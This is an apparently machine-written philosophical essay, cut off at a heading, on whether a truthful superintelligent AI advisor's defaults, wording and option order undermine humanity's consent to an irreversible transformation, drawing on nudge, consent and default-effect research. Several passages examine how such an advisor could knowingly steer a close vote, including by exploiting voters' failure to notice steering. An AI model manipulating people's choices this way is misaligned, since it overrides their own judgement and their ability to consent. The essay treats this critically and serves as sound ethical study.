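# How a superintelligent advisor's defaults, framing and ordering affect collective consent to an irreversible transformation

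## Choice architecture, consent and the case of the advisor

Choice architecture is the deliberate arrangement of the conditions under which other people choose, including the order of the options, the words that describe them and what happens to someone who makes no choice. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in everyday matters such as school lunches, pensions and medical forms. Philosophers have studied when a person's consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong that person. The two subjects meet wherever someone needs another's consent and also controls how the question is presented. The problem is most acute in a still hypothetical case, in which an artificial intelligence that knows far more than any human, means well and tells no lies must present all of humanity with an irreversible choice. It has to present the choice somehow, and if the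 presentation helps determine the answer, it becomes hard to say whether that answer is humanity's or the advisor's.

### The cafeteria

The standard illustration comes from *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), which imagines a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the food she thinks best for them, order the food at random, or try to make her customers as obese as possible. She could also try to give people what they would have picked on their own, which seems respectful. But if their picks depend on the order, they may have no settled preference among those foods for her to follow.

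Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, use the cafeteria example to clarify terms that are often used loosely. A *choice environment* is everything about how people encounter a choice that can influence it, whether or not anyone designed it, so every cafeteria has one. It counts as *choice architecture* only if somebody arranged it knowing how the arrangement would affect what people choose. If a manager with this knowledge is replaced by staff who know nothing about behavioural effects, and they happen to produce nearly the same layout, the diners face essentially the same choice environment, but it is no longer choice architecture.

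A *nudge* is a piece of choice architecture that steers people predictably while leaving every option open and easy to take. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but moving the desserts so far away that the walk puts people off is choice architecture that doesn't count as a nudge. As Ivanković and Moles note, the original definition also required a nudge to make people better off by their own standards. Many later writers have dropped that condition because standard examples, such as making organ donation the default, mainly benefit someone other than the donor. Under this broader definition, a manager who puts the most profitable sandwich in the best spot is also nudging.

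Sunstein and Thaler recommend a policy they call *libertarian paternalism*, which steers people towards what will make them better off, by their own judgment, without taking any option away. Unlike the manager with the sandwich, a manager who puts the salad first because she believes her customers will be glad of it, and who leaves the cake within reach, is a libertarian paternalist.

In *Choice Architecture* (2012), Thaler and Sunstein define a *default* as the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. A side dish that comes with the meal unless the diner asks for another is a default. So is membership of a company pension when the employer enrols staff automatically and lets them leave. Far fewer people end up saving when they have to sign up themselves.

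A *frame* is one of several ways of presenting the same information about the same options. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a risky medical procedure. Patients told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years agree to it far more readily than patients told that 10 percent are dead after five years. The two statements are equivalent. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused only by a change of frame, and this one occurs in doctors as well as patients.

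### What makes consent valid

A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her agreement commits a grave wrong, but her agreement usually makes the surgery permissible. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* defines *valid consent* as consent that releases someone from a duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions for the release to work: the person must be competent to decide, have enough information, and agree voluntarily. Agreement is not voluntary if it is coerced. On the definition that most philosophers accept, one person coerces another by threatening that a refusal will leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. Lies violate the information requirement, and so do some statements that are not lies, such as a despairing prognosis given in obscure Latin to keep the patient hopeful.

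Philosophers disagree about whether a patient must understand the information given in order to consent. On one view the patient must understand the purpose, the risks and the alternatives. On another the doctor need only take reasonable steps to explain them, and the patient need grasp only the rough nature of the procedure. Dougherty looks to the duties of the person who asks for consent. Suppose a physician fails to mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile, and the patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form. The signature does not justify the operation, because it results from the physician's failure to put the patient in a good enough position to choose. Dougherty's general principle is that if one person has a duty to help another decide, and a breach of that duty explains the decision, then the decision cannot justify what the first person goes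 on to do. On this account, assessing consent requires examining what the other party did beforehand, including how it put the question, as well as the chooser's state of mind.

Good intentions do not lower the standard for consent. Operating on a competent adult who refuses is normally wrong, even when the operation would help her and every physician recommends it. A common reason for requiring consent is that patients tend to be the best judges of their own good. That reason weakens as the advisor's knowledge grows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already discusses algorithms that might reliably predict which treatments patients will be glad to have had. But consent may also matter because people ought to govern their own lives, or because nobody should be subject to another's arbitrary control. Those reasons still apply when the advisor is nearly always right, and if anything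 its greater knowledge makes arbitrary control easier.

The requirements for consent also rise with the stakes. Hardly anyone thinks a busy nurse must lecture each patient on the risks of a blood draw. The case for full, formal consent is stronger when an intervention is riskier, more final and more controversial in its values, and a permanent change to human nature would rank about as high as anything could on all three.

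### What "collective" and "authentic" add

A patient can refuse treatment by saying no, but a public has no such simple way to refuse, because its members disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes collective decisions as decisions for a group that are meant to bind all its members. They bind people who voted no and people who could not vote, such as young children, and a permanent decision also affects everyone born later.

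Philosophers have given different reasons why a majority's decision should bind everyone else. John Locke held that anyone who consents to the creation of a political society thereby consents to majority rule. For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the members of a community put themselves under its "general will", the will of the community as a whole, which can emerge only from a properly organised democratic procedure. Outvoted members can still reply to both that the majority's will is not theirs. Locke himself thought that nobody may consent to certain things, including arbitrary rule. Douglas Rae makes a more economic argument, that majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting what she wants over the long run, provided that people have no special preference for the status quo. This argument does not support a single vote on a permanent change, because there is no long run of votes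 and some voters may have a special preference for the status quo.

Unanimity would meet the complaint of the outvoted, but the effort needed to reach a decision becomes enormous as a rule approaches unanimity. There is a precedent for asking for something between a majority and unanimity. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing set out criteria for the clinical use of germline editing, meaning changes to DNA that pass to a person's descendants. Their statement, which appears in Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, required "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It added that although each nation regulates its own affairs, all nations share the human genome. The philosopher Françoise Baylis has long supported the requirement. More than seven years later, after the third of these summits and with consensus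 still not reached, Baylis (2023) conceded in *Human Genome Editing* that it may prove unattainable but maintained that everyone would be better off for having tried.

Collective consent is authentic when the public's approval is valid and also expresses the public's own judgement, not the presenter's. A people could be competent, well informed and free from threats, and still approve a proposal mainly because of where it appeared on the page. What counts as a people's consent at all is an older dispute. Miller, in *Consent*, recalls that for Thomas Hobbes continued obedience to the laws was enough, whereas Rousseau wanted a direct and voluntary act. Rousseau imagined yearly assemblies at which the people would vote on whether to keep their present form of government. Yearly votes can help with authenticity because, if last year's answer merely reflected how the question was presented, presenting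 it differently this year may reveal that.

### The referendum example

Now suppose there are no yearly votes, and a world public must choose once among three options: stay as it is, make a partial change that it can later reverse, or make a full change to human nature or the human way of living that nobody can ever undo. The last option is an *irreversible transformation*. For example, the partial change might be a treatment that people can stop taking, and the full change might be an alteration of the mind that every later generation inherits.

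Nearly everything the voters know about these options comes from *the advisor*, a truthful and well-meaning AI that knows far more than humans and is far better at predicting how people will respond. The advisor must list the options in some order. It can describe the full change as a gain over present life, describe present life as a loss compared with the full change, or look for another wording. There must also be a rule for what happens if too few people vote.

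The voters' dependence is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that people facing increasingly complicated choices are heading for a dilemma. Without AI they become ineffective, but if they rely on it, the priorities that steer their lives come less and less from themselves. Koralus worries in particular that nudging at this scale could invisibly shape the collective mind and inhibit the decentralised learning through which people find out what is true. An employee puzzled by a pension form can ask a colleague or read a newspaper, but in the referendum example colleagues and newspapers also got their facts from the advisor.

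Four features separate the referendum from that pension form. First, the advisor predicts responses very well. Ivanković and Moles distinguish control over an environment from control over its behavioural effects. Any manager who can move the trays controls the environment, but controlling the effects also requires knowing what moving the trays will do. A pension administrator has only rough knowledge of this kind, while the advisor has a great deal.

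*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that so much foresight does not take the decision away from the voters. However well a superintelligence simulates a person, that person is still the reason for the decision, and someone overridden by manipulation is in effect no longer present to decide. A commenter objects that anyone who can predict how an outcome depends on the inputs, work backwards from a chosen outcome, and select the inputs can determine the outcome, within the limits of what those inputs can do. Nobody directs the heat through each part of a kettle, but the person who lit the stove still boiled the water. The objection seems right about power, but the limits matter too, because a truthful advisor can select only among true presentations, and experiments are needed to show how far those move people.

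Permanence is a further problem. An employee who regrets joining the pension plan can opt out, and libertarian paternalism is libertarian because it preserves that choice. In a footnote, Sunstein and Thaler mention the political theorist Dennis Thompson's criteria for justified paternalism, one of which is that the intervention be temporary and reversible. They find the criteria sensible in many respects but object that Thompson neglects the inevitable effects of defaults and frames. Both points apply to the referendum, since some influence is unavoidable and voters cannot opt out once the vote is over. Medicine normally lets patients withdraw consent after giving it, but voters cannot retract a vote. This is tolerable in ordinary politics partly because there will be another election.

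The decision also applies to everyone, so even a small effect of wording can change the outcome for all of humanity. If the wording of a pension form shifts two employees in every hundred, only those two save differently. But suppose that in a referendum the full change leads the status quo by 45 percent to 43, with the rest of the votes going to the partial change. A wording that shifts two voters in every hundred from the full change to the status quo would reverse the result.

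Lastly, the people who live with the result may hold different values from the people who voted for it. A retired employee judges her pension by much the same standards as when she enrolled, but people who have undergone the full transformation might approve of it because it changed their values.

None of these features involves a lie or a threat. An advisor that deceived or threatened the public would be dangerous, but it would pose no great puzzle, because it would violate the ordinary conditions for consent. The harder cases are more like one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an open question, in which a doctor makes a prognosis sound better by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end. Even if every sentence is true and the patient hears them all, the order influences the patient's view, and a doctor who avoided that order would have to use another.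 The advisor is in the same position with several billion people. Competent, informed and unthreatened voters might approve the full change under one truthful presentation and reject it under another that is equally truthful.

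## Which presentation choices cannot be avoided

A doctor who puts the hopeful news first and last can point out that the news had to come somewhere. Defenders of nudging have made a general argument out of this reply, the *inevitability argument*. It runs as follows:

1. Every choice environment influences what people choose.
2. Whoever is in charge of a choice environment must leave it in some state or other.
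3. So she will influence people whatever she does.
4. Nobody does wrong merely by doing something she cannot avoid.
5. So there is nothing wrong in itself with arranging a choice environment deliberately.

Thaler and Sunstein also conclude that she should pick the arrangement that makes people better off. They rely on the argument so heavily that they call many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter", as Ivanković and Moles point out. But line 5 does not follow from the lines above it without a further premise. According to line 3, nobody can avoid influencing people, but line 5 is about influencing them on purpose. Most of the debate is about the step from one to the other.

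### Four claims about what is inevitable

Defenders of the inevitability claim have differed on what is inevitable. Sunstein and Thaler wrote in 2003 that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". Thom Brooks, writing about medical consent, says that nudges are inevitable. Sunstein (2024) says that choice architecture is, and he thinks even people committed to freedom cannot eliminate it. Ivanković and Moles separate these three claims from a fourth, that influence is inevitable.

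Paternalism is the easiest to avoid. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director could arrange the food to maximise profits or leave the layout to chance, and in neither case would she be trying to benefit her customers. Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher critical of nudging, similarly argues that a government is not being paternalistic if it decides it has no business improving people's welfare through design. An advisor could likewise make its presentation as short as possible without considering whether that benefits anyone.

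Nudging is avoidable too. One way to avoid it is to make an option hard to choose, though this would not please critics of nudging. Carolyn stops nudging once she moves the desserts out of easy reach, and an advisor would stop if it demanded forty pages of forms from anyone who wants to vote for the status quo. *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) defines a nudge as an intervention that aims to steer people. On that definition, a gentler way to avoid nudging is to arrange the options without that aim, whatever effects the arrangement has.

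The claim that some influence is inevitable is easier to defend, and critics of nudging mostly accept it. An advisor who only gave information would still have some influence. *For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg 2016) retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who early in his career defended a housekeeper, Mrs Jones, against a charge of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She hoped Simon would tell her whether to accept a plea deal, but he insisted that the decision was hers. He went through the arguments for the deal, then those against it, and ended by saying that accepting would probably have no bad practical consequences but "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but took the deal after a more experienced colleague went over the same considerations with her. He left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about the remote possibility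 of jail, and did not mention justice.

The colleague changed several things at once, and he had stared in disbelief at her first answer, so nobody can tell what changed her mind. But Simon was trying hard to leave the choice to his client and seems to have steered her anyway. Choosing which facts to give can also steer people. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about others nearby who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Six months later, the researchers found small positive effects on saving and school enrolment. Films about villagers who tried and failed would have been just as factual, but might have discouraged the viewers.

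Good design can cancel some influences. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff note that a choice environment can sometimes be neutral, and that education, training or better design could make neutrality more common. For example, a doctor could give a patient both the survival rate and the death rate. Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, replies that the doctor must then state one of them first, which introduces an order effect. She could warn the patient about order effects too, but Director wonders whether that would only raise the problem again at another level. If he is right, some influence always remains. But it may be weaker than the influence the doctor removed, so an advisor that cannot eliminate its influence may still be able to reduce it.

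Gregory Mitchell, an early critic of Sunstein and Thaler, argued in 2005 that people stay under these influences only as long as they respond irrationally. Just asking them to give reasons for their choices, he said, can weaken the effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. Gelfand's *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016) gives a similar answer to the claim that surgeons cannot avoid nudging patients towards or away from an operation. Ivanković and Moles accept that reflection can work but doubt that it can work everywhere. They imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how a layout influences people and has her staff ask students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a student in his last year, takes this seriously for a while. Then exams and his social life distract him, he stops noticing the posters, and the layout influences him again. Even if he stayed conscientious, his attention is too limited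 for him to reflect on every choice environment he meets.

This reply is more persuasive about lunch than about the referendum, because a single vote on the future of human nature is a good use of people's limited attention. Some voters still won't think it through, and they could decide a close vote. Those who do will rely on material that, in the referendum example, comes almost entirely from the advisor.

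### Influence on purpose

The claim about choice architecture is the hardest to settle, because choice architecture requires someone who knows what the arrangement will do. Many critics concede that influence is everywhere and object only to planned influence. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch took this position in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid doing so, and that a nudged choice is arguably no less a person's own if similar weaknesses would have affected it without the nudge. Yet they maintain that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

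Hausman and Welch say that even a rational argument may succeed because of the speaker's soft smile or air of authority, and that perhaps no persuasion is free of such help. They still see a great difference between trying to convince someone with facts and valid arguments and trying to exploit her inattention so that she picks something she does not judge best. If they are right, two advisors could send voters the same text, one to explain the options and the other to get a yes, and only the second would do wrong. Grüne-Yanoff adds that a government can avoid a morally suspect relationship with its citizens by declining to nudge them. Some critics call the nudger's power "alien control", a worry that Schmidt takes up for democratic government.

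Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example that supports these critics. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones uses the crush to bump him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Noggle concludes that unavoidable influences on people do not, by themselves, make it legitimate to influence them deliberately by non-rational means.

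Director discusses the case while defending the validity of consent given under a frame. He argues that if a doctor will manipulate the patient whichever frame she uses, the wrong of manipulation counts equally against both frames and cannot help her decide between them. She should then decide on other grounds, such as the patient's interests. Similarly, Jones should bump people in a way that harms nobody or does someone some good. On this view, Jones acted wrongly by harming his rival. Director does not claim that inevitability stops a frame from being manipulative.

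The reply works only if the wrong is equal on both sides, which Hausman and Welch deny. Suppose Jones knows that the job would make his rival miserable, and shoves him off the train for the rival's own good. If harm were the only problem, the shove would be fine, but most people would probably still object that Jones had no right to decide this for him. Thomas Douglas raises a related problem for the defence that a nudge merely replaces one influence with another of a similar kind. He argues that if this makes typical nudges harmless, then a neurochemical intervention that seems intuitively wrong is harmless too.

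The subway case differs somewhat from framing, however. Jones pushes harder than the crowd would have, while a doctor who says "90 percent survive" uses no more force than one who says "10 percent die". Ivanković and Moles similarly observe that a planned layout may influence customers less than the one it replaces, for instance if Carolyn's customers want balanced meals and the old layout kept tempting them with desserts.

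### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and James

Now suppose that Jones could foresee where every shift of his weight would send every passenger, and that standing still would also put somebody off the train. He could no longer call any outcome an accident. Ivanković and Moles think that a knowledgeable choice architect is in much the same position.

In Ivanković and Moles's example, Carolyn now runs a single cafeteria. She can predict fairly well what her customers will eat under each possible layout, including if she touches nothing or shuffles the food at random. If she touches nothing, she has therefore still picked one known effect over the others, and she is accountable for it. Suppose that a dish with added iron would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with hemochromatosis, a rare condition in which the body accumulates iron. A manager who knows this is similarly answerable whether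 she puts the dish in the best spot or finds it there and leaves it. Ivanković and Moles infer that acting and refraining are morally close whenever the choice architect can predict the results of both.

Ivanković and Moles say much the same about intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. They rely partly on experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often treated a foreseen harm as if the agent had intended it. They note that people did not usually treat foreseen benefits this way, so the experiments support their point less well in the advisor's case.

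Suppose a customer complains that Carolyn is manipulating him. She can answer that she had to use some layout and knew roughly what each would lead people to choose. He may still object to the choices she steers people toward, but not to her having arranged the food. This version of the inevitability argument shows that deliberate influence is unavoidable, but only for architects who can predict the effects of their choices well. It also leaves out the conclusion that they should promote welfare. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff likewise hold that even where neutrality is impossible, the direction of a nudge needs its own justification, since what is good for the chooser may differ from what is good for the public.

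Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of only one arrangement, which he tries out when he gets a cafeteria to manage. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has a fair complaint against Bill, because Bill could have chosen not to use what he knew and then would not have controlled what anybody ate. James knows as much as Carolyn and inherits a layout that untrained staff happened to make almost identical to hers. He sees what effect it will have and happily leaves it unchanged. If the customer has a complaint against Carolyn, he seems to have the same one against James.

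James is the best of these cases. Any objection that applies to Carolyn seems to apply to him too, since he knows what she knew and wants what she wanted. But that does not settle whether both are open to complaint or neither is. A customer who dislikes being under anyone's control will dislike James too after learning what James knew.

The comparison with Bill awkwardly implies that the more an architect can control, the less her customers can justifiably complain of being controlled, and the advisor could control more than anyone. Ivanković and Moles can reply that although Carolyn's knowledge removes this complaint, it makes her more responsible for the result, since she must defend the effects of whatever layout she uses, including one she inherited. That reply is reasonable for a cafeteria manager, whose customers can go elsewhere or get her sacked, but less satisfying where the public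 has no comparable remedy.

Another of their examples is less reassuring than they may have intended. Carolyn wants to promote a vegan dish among meat eaters. She expects them to notice the steering and resist if the dish is in the most prominent spot, so she uses the second most prominent. This requires her to know a lot about how her customers will react. She had to put the dish somewhere, but she did not have to treat their failure to notice the steering as an advantage, and the need for some layout does not excuse doing so. An advisor that could predict resistance would have many more opportunities to reason this way.

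Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, reaches a similar conclusion while conceding more to the critics. He agrees that deliberate nudging is often easy to avoid but denies that it matters whether a nudge is deliberate. Someone who picks the warning sign most likely to make people careful near a power station does nothing wrong. In an artificial environment, Grill argues, leaving a layout alone needs as much justification as changing it, provided the change would be no burden. It can be wrong, however, to influence people for an aim outside one's legitimate concerns. Keeping trespassers safe is clearly a legitimate concern of a power company, but it is far less clear that getting a particular answer about human nature is a legitimate concern of an AI, even one asked to explain the options.

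### Predicting crowds and predicting people

Carolyn can predict how a layout will shift choices across a crowd, but not what Jeff will eat. The advisor may be able to predict what each individual will choose. That makes it look like the limiting case of the argument, an architect that cannot avoid controlling any of the people it advises.

An advisor that knows which wording wins a close referendum, though, controls the result even if it can't predict how any particular person will respond. Predicting individuals changes its relation to each voter. Carolyn can truthfully tell Jeff that she had no idea what he would pick. But the advisor might know that a certain woman will vote for the full change if it describes the change as a gain and against it if it describes present life as a loss, so it knowingly settles her vote whichever description it gives her.

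This control is limited by how well the advisor knows the effects of its choices. A choice architect with few options can easily know the effects of all of them. Ivanković and Moles mention a prison warden who has only green paint to put over a red wall and good evidence that green calms the inmates. That is enough to make his influence inevitable, even though he is not an expert. The advisor can put the same facts in countless ways and may never have worked out the effects of most of them. But Ivanković and Moles require only a fairly good idea of the effects, so the advisor would probably know enough to have this control. The more important limit is that many voters may give the same answer however the advisor puts the question. The advisor has no control of the relevant kind over those voters, and if there are enough of them, it has none over the result.

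The advisor would take over the role of choice architect, with more foresight than any human could have. Ivanković and Moles remark in a footnote that artificial intelligence might one day eliminate this role, though in 2025 they thought that was still distant. To eliminate it, the advisor would have to stop arranging the choice or stop knowing the effects of the arrangement.

### Silence, chance and deliberate ignorance

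The advisor could try to stop influencing the vote by saying nothing. But the voters depend on it for nearly everything they know about the options, and it can predict how they will vote without its help. They may vote to keep the life they know, or rumours may lead them to choose the full change. Either way, an advisor that foresees the result and keeps quiet is in James's position. Silence also does a harm that leaving the trays alone did not, because people who lack the essential facts cannot give informed consent. Silence might have avoided these problems earlier, before anyone proposed the transformation or came to rely on the advisor. The advisor can still stay silent on particular points, for example by explaining all three options without saying which it prefers.

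T. M. Wilkinson suggests randomising how options are presented, so that no person is "under anyone else's control". Grill thinks this would seem silly in practice. Ivanković and Moles ask what it would mean to randomise a park, or a doctor's way of explaining a diagnosis. They also worry that a truly random cafeteria layout could give the iron-rich dish the best spot. If Carolyn, who runs the cafeteria, first removes the harmful layouts, she is already doing some choice architecture, and they see no obvious reason why she should not remove the useless ones too.

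These objections have less force for a ballot. Three options can appear in six orders, and an advisor could show each order to a sixth of the voters without anything silly or harmful happening. But it matters how the advisor randomises. In the earlier example, the full change beats the status quo by 45 percent to 43 under one wording and loses by 43 to 45 under another. If the advisor tosses one coin for the whole world, the coin decides the referendum. As Wilkinson wanted, nobody has imposed a will on the public, but the public's judgement has not decided the result either. If the advisor tosses a coin for each voter, about half will see each wording and the expected result is a tie at 44 percent. A tie would at least show that neither option has a lead that is independent of the wording.

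Wordings are harder to randomise than orders. There are only six possible orders, so the advisor can give each an equal chance. Nobody can list every reasonable description of a permanent change to human nature, so somebody must decide which ones to draw from. If the advisor decides, and can predict the effect of each description, it can choose the average effect of the draw by choosing which descriptions to include.

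The remaining option is for the advisor not to work out how its words will affect the vote. Grill describes designers of a public park who consider only cost and appearance. Their open lawn may still encourage sport, but if that played no part in their decision, he expects sceptics about nudging not to object. An advisor could similarly choose its words only for accuracy and clarity. If it really did not know how they would affect the vote, it would lack the knowledge that gave Carolyn her control.

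A rule against considering how presentation affects behaviour has several problems. Grill points out that designers who know that behavioural research exists must either use it or actively avoid using it, and that compliance with such a rule is hard to monitor. A designer can let the effect on behaviour decide whenever the official criteria are nearly tied, and an advisor with thousands of equally accurate sentences to choose from would face such ties constantly. The advisor also has to predict how people will understand an explanation in order to explain anything well, and knowing how voters will understand an option helps it predict how they will vote. Finally, ignorance is not always an excuse. A manager who suspects that a dish is dangerous and avoids finding out is still to blame if a customer falls ill. Similarly, an advisor that could easily discover that a true sentence will mislead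 millions of people ought to check.

A more modest rule would let the advisor predict what people will understand but forbid it from choosing a presentation based on how people are likely to vote in response. How much this helps depends on why planned influence is objectionable. If the problem is the aim of getting a particular answer, as Hausman and Welch suggest, the rule removes most of it. If the problem is that one party knowingly determines what others do, much of it remains, because the advisor may still foresee the result. The rule seems worth having on either view, since it at least rules out reasoning like Carolyn's about the vegan dish.

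### What the advisor must settle and what it can leave out

Some apparent details of presentation may be part of what people are choosing. Nissan-Rozen's *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy* uses the example of Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion that engaged couples should sign a prenuptial agreement by default. Signing because it is the default might be a different act from signing when the default is to rely on state law. If a perfectly rational couple could care about the difference, a government that changes the default has replaced one option with another, which a mere nudge is not supposed to do. In everyday cases, people usually agree about which details are part of the option and which are only presentation. In the referendum, however, a voter could rationally care whether humanity transformed itself by voting to do so or because too few people voted. The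 advisor should therefore present the rule for what happens when people don't vote as part of the proposal.

The argument that some influence is inevitable can excuse the advisor only for influence it cannot avoid. Even then the excuse is limited, because the advisor must put the options in some order but never has to use the order that favours its preferred result. Adding a recommendation or adapting the message to each voter is avoidable, so it needs a different justification.

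| Presentation choice | Can the advisor avoid it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | No | Each voter meets one option before another, even if the order varies between voters. |
| Wording | No | Every description uses some words, and there is no complete list to draw from at random. |
| Baseline for comparison | No | If the advisor does not supply one, voters will supply their own. |
| Level of detail | No | Nobody could take in everything the advisor knows, so it must leave things out. |
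| Result of inaction | No | Something will happen if too few people vote. |
| A recommended option | Yes | It can explain all three options and endorse none. |
| Personal tailoring | Yes | It can give every voter the same text, or draw each voter's version at random. |
| Emotional colour | Mostly | No wording is perfectly flat, but it need not add music, moving stories or a warm voice. |
| Repetition | Yes | It can make each point once and return to it only when a voter asks. |
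| Timing | Partly | The vote needs a date, but the advisor need not choose the day when it expects the most favourable mood. |

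## Defaults: what happens if nobody decides

The referendum needs two defaults, one for people who do not vote and one for when no option gets enough votes. Researchers have measured the effect of defaults in dozens of experiments, nearly all of them about much smaller decisions than this one.

### Effort, advice and the reference point

People may keep a default because doing so takes no work, while changing it may mean finding a form, making a phone call or thinking about their own death. They may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, a default can set the *reference point*, the baseline from which people count gains and losses. An employee enrolled in a pension by default sees leaving as giving up savings, while one who has to sign up sees joining as giving up pay. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so both are inclined to keep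 the default.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, without changing the plan's economic terms. They found signs that employees kept the defaults both out of inertia and because they took them as advice. Enrollment among new employees was 50 percent under the old rule and 86 percent under the new one, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021). Many also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea compared people hired before and after the change and did not assign them at random, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the gap in enrollment, but it could hardly explain why so many ended up with exactly the preset rate and fund.

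*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers in which the reference point is easier to see. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6 percent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable service, 58 percent preferred what they had, and under 6 percent wanted the other group's service. Choosing one combination in a survey is as easy as choosing another, so effort explains little of this preference for the current service. Habit may explain some of it, since a household that has learned to live with power cuts has less to gain from avoiding them.

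In a world vote that people debate for months, effort would matter little to those who vote, but a great deal to those who stay at home, because they would be counted as choosing the default. The implied recommendation would probably survive the debate and could grow stronger, since voters would wonder why the advisor proposed that default. It could also backfire, as in an experiment listed by White and colleagues in which sceptical shoppers turned against preset options. The reference point would survive too, because every voter has lived an untransformed life.

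### How much defaults move people

In the best-known experiment on defaults, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. Two groups were given a default that they could change with one click. When the default was to donate, 82 percent chose to be donors, compared with 42 percent when it was not to donate. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 percent of them chose to donate.

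Comparison with the group that had no default suggests that the default of donating contributed almost nothing to the 40-point gap, while the default of not donating put off nearly half of the people who would otherwise have agreed. This fits poorly with the reassuring claim in the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* that people are susceptible to a nudge when they already wanted the option it favours, because most people here seem to have wanted to donate, and the default that moved them was the one against donation. However, their answers may show only that they had no settled view until somebody asked.

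Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to sign up as donors, between 4 and 28 percent had done so. In the countries that presumed consent, at least 86 percent counted as consenting, and in most of them nearly everybody did. But these figures include everyone who had not objected, even people who had never thought about it. Actual donations also depend on such things as hospitals and families, and *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many. A referendum that treated silence as approval could produce a similarly overwhelming "yes" without showing what most people think.

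Jachimowicz and colleagues later pooled 58 default studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. On the usual conversion for yes-or-no choices, this would turn an even split into about 77 percent to 23. Results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people chose an option less often when it was the default. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested whether defaults had more effect when keeping them was easier and, according to White and colleagues, found no such pattern. If that is right, the two mechanisms most likely to keep working through a long public debate, perceived recommendation and attachment to the existing state of affairs,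 are also stronger than ease.

### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none, so an average of published results tends to be too high. A dispute over this *publication bias* began in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on various nudges, including defaults, and reported an average effect size of 0.43.

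*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, and the evidence was undecided for nudges that change the structure of a decision, the group that includes defaults. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues) tried three other corrections and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. It nevertheless named defaults as an exception to its title, based on the 58 studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues had pooled. Correction also shrinks the average effect in the wider literature. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures, and the corrected average was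 0.063, down from 0.173.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes how people have read the 2022 corrections. About 91 percent of the effects in the data are positive. The correction models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data could arise if nudges seldom backfire, mostly do little and occasionally do a lot. A method that drops the symmetry assumption and uses only positive results puts their average at 0.37, with a range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.60. Because that figure leaves out the cases where a nudge backfired, it can't replace the overall average, but it does show that an average near zero is compatible with many real effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, goes further and calls both the published and the corrected averages meaningless,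 because the underlying studies measure things that cannot be compared. The largest effect in the collection comes from a study with little relevance to ballots, in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and found that customers ate more.

For the referendum, the spread of effects matters more than their average. Szaszi and colleagues note that if publication bias is severe, 95 percent of the effects lie within 1.14 of an average of 0.03. An official who picks a nudge without knowing which ones work should therefore expect very little from it. But the advisor is good at predicting what works, so it could pick from the top of the range. The top of the range for a single question is unclear, because much of the spread comes from differences between situations, and some may come from publication bias itself. Even a small effect would be enough in a close vote. An effect of 0.04 turns an even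 split into about 52 percent to 48, moving roughly as many voters as it took to reverse the 45–43 result in the earlier example.

### Whether time to think removes the effect

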